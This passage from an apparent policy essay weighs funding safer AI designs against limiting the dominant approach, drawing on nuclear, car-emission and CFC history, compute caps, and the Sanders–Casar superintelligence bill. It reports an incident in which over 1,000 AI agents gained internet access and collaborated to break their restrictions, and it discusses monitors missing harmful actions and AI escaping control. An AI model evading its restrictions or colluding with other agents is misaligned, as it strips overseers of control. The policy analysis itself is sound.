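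Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports holding general-purpose AI back longest where mistakes would be hardest to reverse, such as in power grids. A single tax on all industries may not achieve this, because it delays the firms that expect to suffer from a disaster themselves. A social media company might adopt a harmful system early because other people would bear most of the damage. They suggest a separate tax for each industry, or rules that temporarily keep the technology out of the most dangerous uses. Narrow systems could keep serving those industries in the meantime.

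Other economists have looked for rules that work when a regulator does not know how a company learns about danger. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommends a fixed tax on risky research and a firm limit on experiments. For technology that people cannot withdraw, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) favours limiting the pace of development and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. Both models leave more room for restrictions in advance than Gans does.

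### Reaching today's users or insuring against failure

Supporters of safety work on leading models can argue that it improves systems already in wide use, while a safer alternative with no customers prevents no harm. For example, if a system takes a billion actions a day and a better monitor prevents one harmful action per million actions, the monitor prevents 1,000 harmful actions a day.

Outside researchers can help only if their work applies to the models people use. *Position* (2025), which argues for wider access to AI models, proposes that companies release a small, open "analog" of each leading model they deploy. Researchers could develop safety methods on the small model, and the company could then use them on the large one. This would be much cheaper than giving everyone access to a leading system, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a more capable one.

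Funding an alternative is more like buying insurance. Suppose a government spends $200 million on one. It estimates a 10% chance that the dominant approach will prove too unsafe for some important use, and a 20% chance that the money will make the alternative ready by then. That gives a 2% chance that the alternative will be both needed and ready, so the spending is worth the cost if the alternative would then be worth at least $10 billion.

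An alternative works as insurance only if people get a warning and have time to switch. It would help a health service that had discovered serious faults in its diagnostic software, but would do little after a sudden and irreversible loss of control. It also has to fail for different reasons than the leading approach. For instance, a non-agentic neural network that developed hidden goals might offer less protection than its funders expected.

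Public money has more influence on an alternative than on the leading approach, because private investors spend so little on alternatives. Another $200 million would add little to what leading companies spend on AI, but it could determine whether a new design gets a proper test. This is a reason to give alternatives more money than their current chance of success might suggest, as long as funders are willing to stop funding them.

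### When safety research speeds up AI

Research on alternatives may also make the dominant approach more capable. A method for training an honest predictor with less data might help ordinary models learn faster. LawZero's researchers acknowledge that a company could use the predictor to plan an agent's actions.

Suppose the leading approach is twice as good as an alternative and would not improve without public research. If that research improves only the alternative, by 20% a year, the alternative catches up in 3.8 years. If it also improves the leading approach by 5% a year, catching up takes 5.2 years. If it improves both by 20% a year, the alternative never catches up, and more powerful versions of both arrive sooner.

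Safety work on leading models carries the same risk. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. *Position* lists faster progress as a benefit of its proposal, but it could be a drawback for someone who thinks AI becomes more harmful as it becomes more capable.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines how much this uncertainty matters to a regulator who must divide computing power before knowing how safety research works. It compares simple rules in a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes. If safety research does not also advance capability, the uncertainty adds at most 0.28 percentage points to the risk. If it might, the uncertainty can add 5.9 points at the main budget, provided customers can use all the computing power that research later frees. Finding out whether safety research advances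 capability would remove that extra risk, but finding out whether it is unproductive would not reduce it.

The spillover also has a benefit in this model. It shortens delays, so customers lose less and the regulator can make room for more safety research. But that benefit depends on the regulator using the gain for safety. A company in a race might use it to move faster.

A funder could restrict publication of methods that add a lot of capability and little safety, but this would make it harder for outsiders to check the work or use it to improve other systems. Publishing failures and test results while withholding some training methods would preserve part of the benefit of open publication.

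### Evidence that should move the money

Governments can test whether buyers see an alternative as a substitute for the leading approach. A health service could offer hospitals an interpretable system at several prices. If making it 10% cheaper than its rival raised its relative use by a third, the elasticity of substitution would be nearly 3, and a temporary subsidy might be enough. If hospitals hardly responded, the alternative would probably need permanent support, and safety work on the systems they already used would look like better value.

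Researchers should test the same safety method on increasingly capable models. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of harmful actions by a small model, 10% by a larger one and 20% by the largest. That trend would be a strong reason to spend more on alternatives, especially if the larger models' mistakes were harder to reverse. If the monitor missed no more than 5% at every size, the case for making the leading approach safer would be stronger.

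Alternatives should face tests as demanding as those for the leading approach, including after customers have connected them to other software. A design would deserve a larger budget if it stayed safer in those conditions and lost little performance as it grew, but not if a customer could turn it into an ordinary agent with a week's work.

Funders can also test for spillovers by asking an independent team to apply an alternative's new methods to an ordinary model. If that model became much more capable but no safer, the programme would be speeding up the approach it was meant to replace.

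## Can a safer design win without limits on the dominant one?

A safer design can win without limits on its rival when buyers get most of the benefit themselves, as software companies do when they adopt memory-safe languages. When the benefit goes mostly to other people, safer designs have done much worse. Since the 1960s, engineers have built nuclear reactors they consider safer, but these are still rare. Catalytic converters and substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals spread within about a decade, once governments restricted the products they replaced.

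### Safer nuclear reactors

More than 80% of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and keep the chain reaction going. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) that this design won largely because of its early start. The US Navy needed a compact engine for submarines, and Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, chose light water for the *Nautilus*, which went to sea in 1955. The government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, so it adapted a naval design for the one that opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

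From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete light-water plants at fixed prices. They lost heavily on these contracts but gained experience and persuaded electricity companies that the design was cheap. The United States also helped European countries buy light-water reactors, and France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969.

Other reactor designs might have done better if they had received as much attention as the dominant one. Gans, citing Cowan, says that heavy-water reactors at first cost less to run and were probably safer. Canada developed them, but few other countries did. Whether they are safer also depends on whether the concern is accidents or the spread of nuclear weapons. India made its first nuclear explosive in 1974 with plutonium from a heavy-water research reactor that Canada had supplied.

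Later engineers tried to remove the danger from the heat that fuel keeps producing after a reactor shuts down. This heat is at first about 6% of full power, or 180 MW in a large reactor that makes 3,000 MW of heat. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt, as it did at Fukushima in 2011. A reactor a tenth of the size produces only 18 MW at first, and if its fuel can also withstand very high temperatures, the heat can escape through the walls without pumps. Engineers call such designs inherently safe.

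Gas-cooled reactors can be designed to cool down safely by themselves, but their commercial record is poor. In 2023 operators at Shidao Bay in China cut off the cooling to two small gas-cooled reactors while they were running, and both cooled down without intervention. Germany connected a 300 MW gas-cooled reactor to the grid in 1985 but closed it within four years, after technical problems and rising costs. South Africa abandoned its programme in 2010 after spending about 9 billion rand without building a reactor. The Shidao Bay plant took 11 years from the start of construction to commercial operation, and it produces about a fifth as much electricity as one large light-water reactor. The small size of its reactors helps make them safer, but it also makes their electricity expensive.

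The newest reactor projects mostly offer buyers something besides safety. X-energy plans to build gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas, which needs high-temperature steam as well as electricity. In 2024, China approved a similar reactor for a petrochemical site, and TerraPower broke ground in Wyoming on a sodium-cooled reactor that can store heat in molten salt, so its owner can sell more electricity when prices are high. A developer of safer AI may also need to offer something besides safety. For instance, a bank might buy an interpretable model because its staff can correct the model's mistakes without paying to retrain it.

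The makers of light-water reactors borrowed some of the safer designs' methods. Westinghouse's AP1000 can cool itself for three days using gravity and natural circulation, without operators or outside power. These methods made the dominant design safer and reduced its rivals' safety advantage.

Some governments restricted nuclear power after accidents, but they usually restricted every kind of reactor. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023 and did not replace them with inherently safe ones. Limits on a dominant technology help whichever substitute is ready and acceptable, which may not be the one that supporters of the limits wanted.

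### Catalytic converters and unleaded petrol

The engineer Eugene Houdry developed a catalytic converter for cars around 1950. It turned carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water, but lead in the petrol ruined it. Drivers also had little reason to pay for cleaner air that everyone would share. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls. They settled the case without admitting to a conspiracy.

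The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Carmakers said this was impossible, and in 1973 regulators gave them an extra year. But they also set interim limits for 1975 strict enough that carmakers fitted most new American cars with catalytic converters. The interim limit for carbon monoxide was 15 grams a mile, compared with 3.4 in the full standard. After further delays, the full limits took effect in 1980 for unburned fuel and 1981 for carbon monoxide. Congress relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides.

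The law set emissions limits but let companies choose how to meet them. Honda showed in the early 1970s that its new engine could meet the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter, which made it harder for American companies to claim that the limits were impossible to meet. A working alternative can therefore help regulators even if it never takes over the market.

Converters also needed unleaded petrol. Regulators made larger filling stations sell it from July 1974, just before the new cars went on sale, so drivers did not face the shortage of stations that held back hydrogen cars. Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, sued over a separate rule reducing lead in ordinary petrol and lost in 1976. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78%, partly because petrol contained less lead and partly because manufacturers had stopped using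 lead solder in most food cans.

### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled the contents of spray cans. They had themselves been a safer substitute for earlier chemicals because they did not burn and were not poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps.

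Other uses kept growing. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required developed countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by 1999. Governments tightened the treaty as the substitutes improved. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch. Gans notes that regulation stimulated first research on the substitutes and then their adoption.

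Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by around 2040. But some of the substitutes, called HFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down too.

| | What governments restricted | First deadlines | Changes to the deadlines | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
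| Light-water reactors | No limits in favour of other reactor designs | None | None | Safer designs stayed rare |
| Cars without converters | Pollution from new cars | 1975–1976 | Delayed to 1980–1981, with one limit relaxed | Converters on most new American cars from 1975 |
| CFCs | Production and use | Half by 1999 | Brought forward to a full phase-out by 1996 in developed countries | About 99% of controlled chemicals gone |

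In both successful cases, a substitute was close to ready when governments acted, unlike when California adopted its car mandate. The limits in those two cases also applied to every company selling in the market, including importers, so a company that switched did not lose customers to one that kept selling the old product.

### Why governments seldom weaken the incumbent

In *Creative destruction or mere niche support?* (2016), the transitions researchers Paula Kivimaa and Florian Kern examined British and Finnish energy-saving policies. They looked for four ways to weaken a regime: taxing or limiting the damage it does, changing the rules of its market, withdrawing its subsidies, and replacing the people who advise the government. Both countries had many policies that supported new technology and few that put pressure on the old.

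Government pressure can help displace a dominant technology, as it did with coal in Britain. Coal supplied about 40% of the country's electricity in 2012. The government began taxing power stations' carbon emissions in 2013, raised the tax to £18 a tonne in 2015, and announced later that year that it would close the remaining coal plants. The last one shut in September 2024. Gas replaced much of the coal at first, so the tax helped another fossil fuel as well as wind power.

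The Netherlands began its "energy transition" in 2001 with much less pressure on established companies. The economics ministry brought companies, researchers and officials together to choose promising technologies and fund experiments. The head of Shell's Dutch business chaired the programme's task force. Kern and Adrian Smith concluded in 2008 that established energy companies had too much influence over the programme for it to change the energy system very deeply.

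Meanwhile, energy companies began building three new coal plants. Renewable sources supplied only about 4% of the country's energy in 2010, and a new government ended the programme soon afterwards. Parliament passed a ban on coal power in 2019, to take full effect in 2030. Two plant owners, RWE and Uniper, demanded compensation through international arbitration but later dropped their claims.

AI Forge is somewhat like the Dutch programme, because leading AI companies helped choose its research questions. A government could start to put some pressure on those companies by withdrawing support. More than 30 American states, for example, exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. On $10 billion of equipment, a 6% tax would raise $600 million, nearly three times what Canada and Germany may give LawZero. But a state that ended its exemption alone might lose the data centre to a neighbour.

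U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a harsher measure in March 2026. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. This would slow the dominant approach, but it could also leave less computing power for alternatives such as Scientist AI.

### Aguirre's caps and liability rules

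Computing power is natural to restrict because it is expensive and easy to count. Aguirre proposes limiting the total computing that goes into a model's output, including its training, to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. A second limit would restrict a system's speed to 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly what 100,000 leading AI chips can do together. Companies would have to report on models above a hundredth of either limit.

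The chips could help enforce the rules. ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed to produce them, and TSMC manufactures most of them. A chip could be designed to connect only to others on an approved list, or to stop working unless its licence was renewed. Its response time could also show roughly where it is. If it answers a signed message within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of the sender, because light cannot make a longer round trip in that time.

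Aguirre admits that a fixed cap would weaken as software improves, and cites a study in which the computing needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a system that needs ten times the permitted amount today would fit under the cap in two and a half years. The cap would have to keep falling to have the same effect.

Companies have also been using more computing power each year. The largest training runs of early 2025 used about half of Aguirre's limit, according to public estimates. At fourfold growth a year, training runs would have reached the limit within six months, so a limit that would once have stopped future systems would now probably affect existing ones.

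The second part of the plan, on liability, would do more to favour particular designs. Systems that were highly autonomous, general and capable would carry strict liability, so victims would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so if an agent caused $100 million in damage, victims could recover the whole amount from any one of the companies responsible. In some cases, executives could face criminal charges.

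A system that lacked one of the three properties would qualify for a "safe harbor" with ordinary liability. This would give companies a reason to build tool AI. A very capable predictor that could not act on its own would qualify, but the law would need to cover cases where a customer turned it into an agent.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill on 23 September 2026 in response to incidents such as one in July, when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and worked together to break their restrictions. Sanders's office said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

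The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before releasing an advanced system. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

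*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as either a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, which include the ability to deceive people or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

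Some people inside the industry support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable agreement with China, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

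Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) is more hostile. It argues that the bill would outlaw existing systems, because one of the precursor traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research. It also objects that people could be punished for reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

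The definition would cause a different problem for safer designs, because its first part covers ability and breadth but not autonomy. If LawZero built a very intelligent general predictor with no goals, the bill could ban it along with the agents it was meant to replace. A narrow biology model would fall outside that part, but the ban on help with weapons might still cover it. Aguirre's rules would suit both systems better.

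Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will expire if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" for that Congress, covering only AI that designs and builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. Such a bill would leave most existing uses of AI alone, but lawmakers would still have to distinguish forbidden research from the ordinary use of AI to write software.

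### The objection from international competition

Opponents of limits argue that a country that restricts its own AI will fall behind one that does not. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones and pause for two years. If the Chinese companies keep up their pace, they will be 15 months ahead when the pause ends.

This objection is stronger for AI than it was for cars or CFCs. The Clean Air Act applied to imported cars, so foreign companies could not undercut American ones at home with dirtier cars. Spray cans gave no country military power, whereas a more capable AI system might help its owner break into another country's computers or design better weapons, even if that country refused to buy the system. Scientists could also detect cheating on the CFC bans by sampling the air, which would not reveal a secret training run. When factories in eastern China released banned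 CFCs in the 2010s, monitoring stations picked up the emissions.

#### The American and Chinese positions

President Trump describes AI as a race. In September 2026, Roll Call quoted him as saying "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he also opposed a "globalist scheme to control" the technology. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but news reports differ on what kind of regulation he then rejected. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation". The headline of Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) uses "robust" instead. Opposing "globalist" regulation would leave more room for American rules than opposing "robust" regulation.

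Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety at the same summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments had agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November.

The talks have produced limited agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But just before the meeting, the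 United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Neither government has agreed to stop building more capable general systems.

#### Replies to the objection

One reply is that a race may have no winner. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that superintelligence would take power from whichever country built it, so the race would only determine "which nation superintelligence gets first". He recommends spending on secure software and controllable AI instead, on the scale of the Apollo programme.

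Suppose two countries each decide whether to limit AI or race to develop it. If both limit it, each gains 3. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 0. If both race, each gains 1. But if racing by one or both countries leads to loss of control, both lose 10. The table shows one country's expected payoffs.

| Its own choice | Other limits, no risk of losing control | Other races, no risk | Other limits, 10% risk | Other races, 10% risk |
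|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Race | 4 | 1 | 2.6 | −0.1 |

In this example, a country does better by racing, whatever the other does, if there is no risk of losing control of AI. If the risk is 10%, it does better by limiting AI when the other country does too, but racing is still slightly better when the other country races. The best response to a country that limits AI changes once the risk exceeds about 7%. The danger of losing control is therefore a strong argument for an agreement and a weaker one for acting alone, and leaders will accept it only if they believe the risk is that high.

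Sanders compares such an agreement to the nuclear treaties that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet Union. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which lasted until 2019, inspectors counted weapons and checked that they were destroyed. Software is harder to count than missiles, so Aguirre wants to track chips. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would be a more modest start.

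Past limits also began in a few countries. Four countries had restricted CFC spray cans by the early 1980s, and only about two dozen signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. China and India joined in the early 1990s, after richer countries had agreed to help pay. The European Community did not require catalytic converters on new petrol cars until 1993, nearly two decades after they became common in the United States. The countries that waited gained little advantage over those that went first, but countries that wait to limit AI might gain more.

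Companies in a country with strict rules may also develop products that sell abroad, as Honda did with its cleaner engine. Foreign hospitals and banks, for example, might buy interpretable models from these companies. Armies and intelligence agencies are less likely to accept a weaker system for the sake of safety.

These replies support some limits much better than others. A country gives up little military strength by requiring a person to approve an AI system's changes to its power grid or its citizens' medical treatment. It can adopt such rules alone, and they would still create a protected market for narrow and non-agentic systems. A cap on the most capable models probably needs the agreement of at least the United States and China, because a country that adopted one alone would bear the burden while every country shared the benefit.

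### When leading companies absorb the safer methods

The dominant companies may adopt the safer methods and stay dominant. Carmakers added catalytic converters to petrol engines, and DuPont sold substitutes for its own CFCs. An AI company might similarly add human-readable concepts to its models or use LawZero's Predictor as a guardrail for its agents.

If the purpose is to prevent harm, absorption succeeds to the extent that it reduces harm. A government that hoped to create new companies or depend less on foreign ones might be disappointed, but the public would still be safer. The result is worse if the company adopts only the part that helps it sell more. If a guardrail blocks 90% of harmful actions and customers respond by running ten times as many agents, as many harmful actions will get through as before.

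Catalytic converters also dealt only with the harms the law limited. They turned carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide, which American law did not then limit, and the cleaner petrol car remained dominant for decades. Readable concepts could likewise end unexplained loan refusals without making an agent less likely to escape control.

Companies can also drop a safety measure that no law requires, whereas carmakers could not choose to drop catalytic converters after 1975. Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if their systems became too dangerous, and says none has taken meaningful steps to honour this. The companies might reply that their systems are not yet that dangerous, but they make that judgement themselves.

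A government could legally require new models to match the results of the absorbed method, for example by setting a maximum rate of harmful actions and having independent testers measure each model against it. It would also have a reason to keep funding a small independent version of the safer design. If a leading company later said a stricter limit was impossible, regulators could point to a system that already met it, as they could with Honda's engine.
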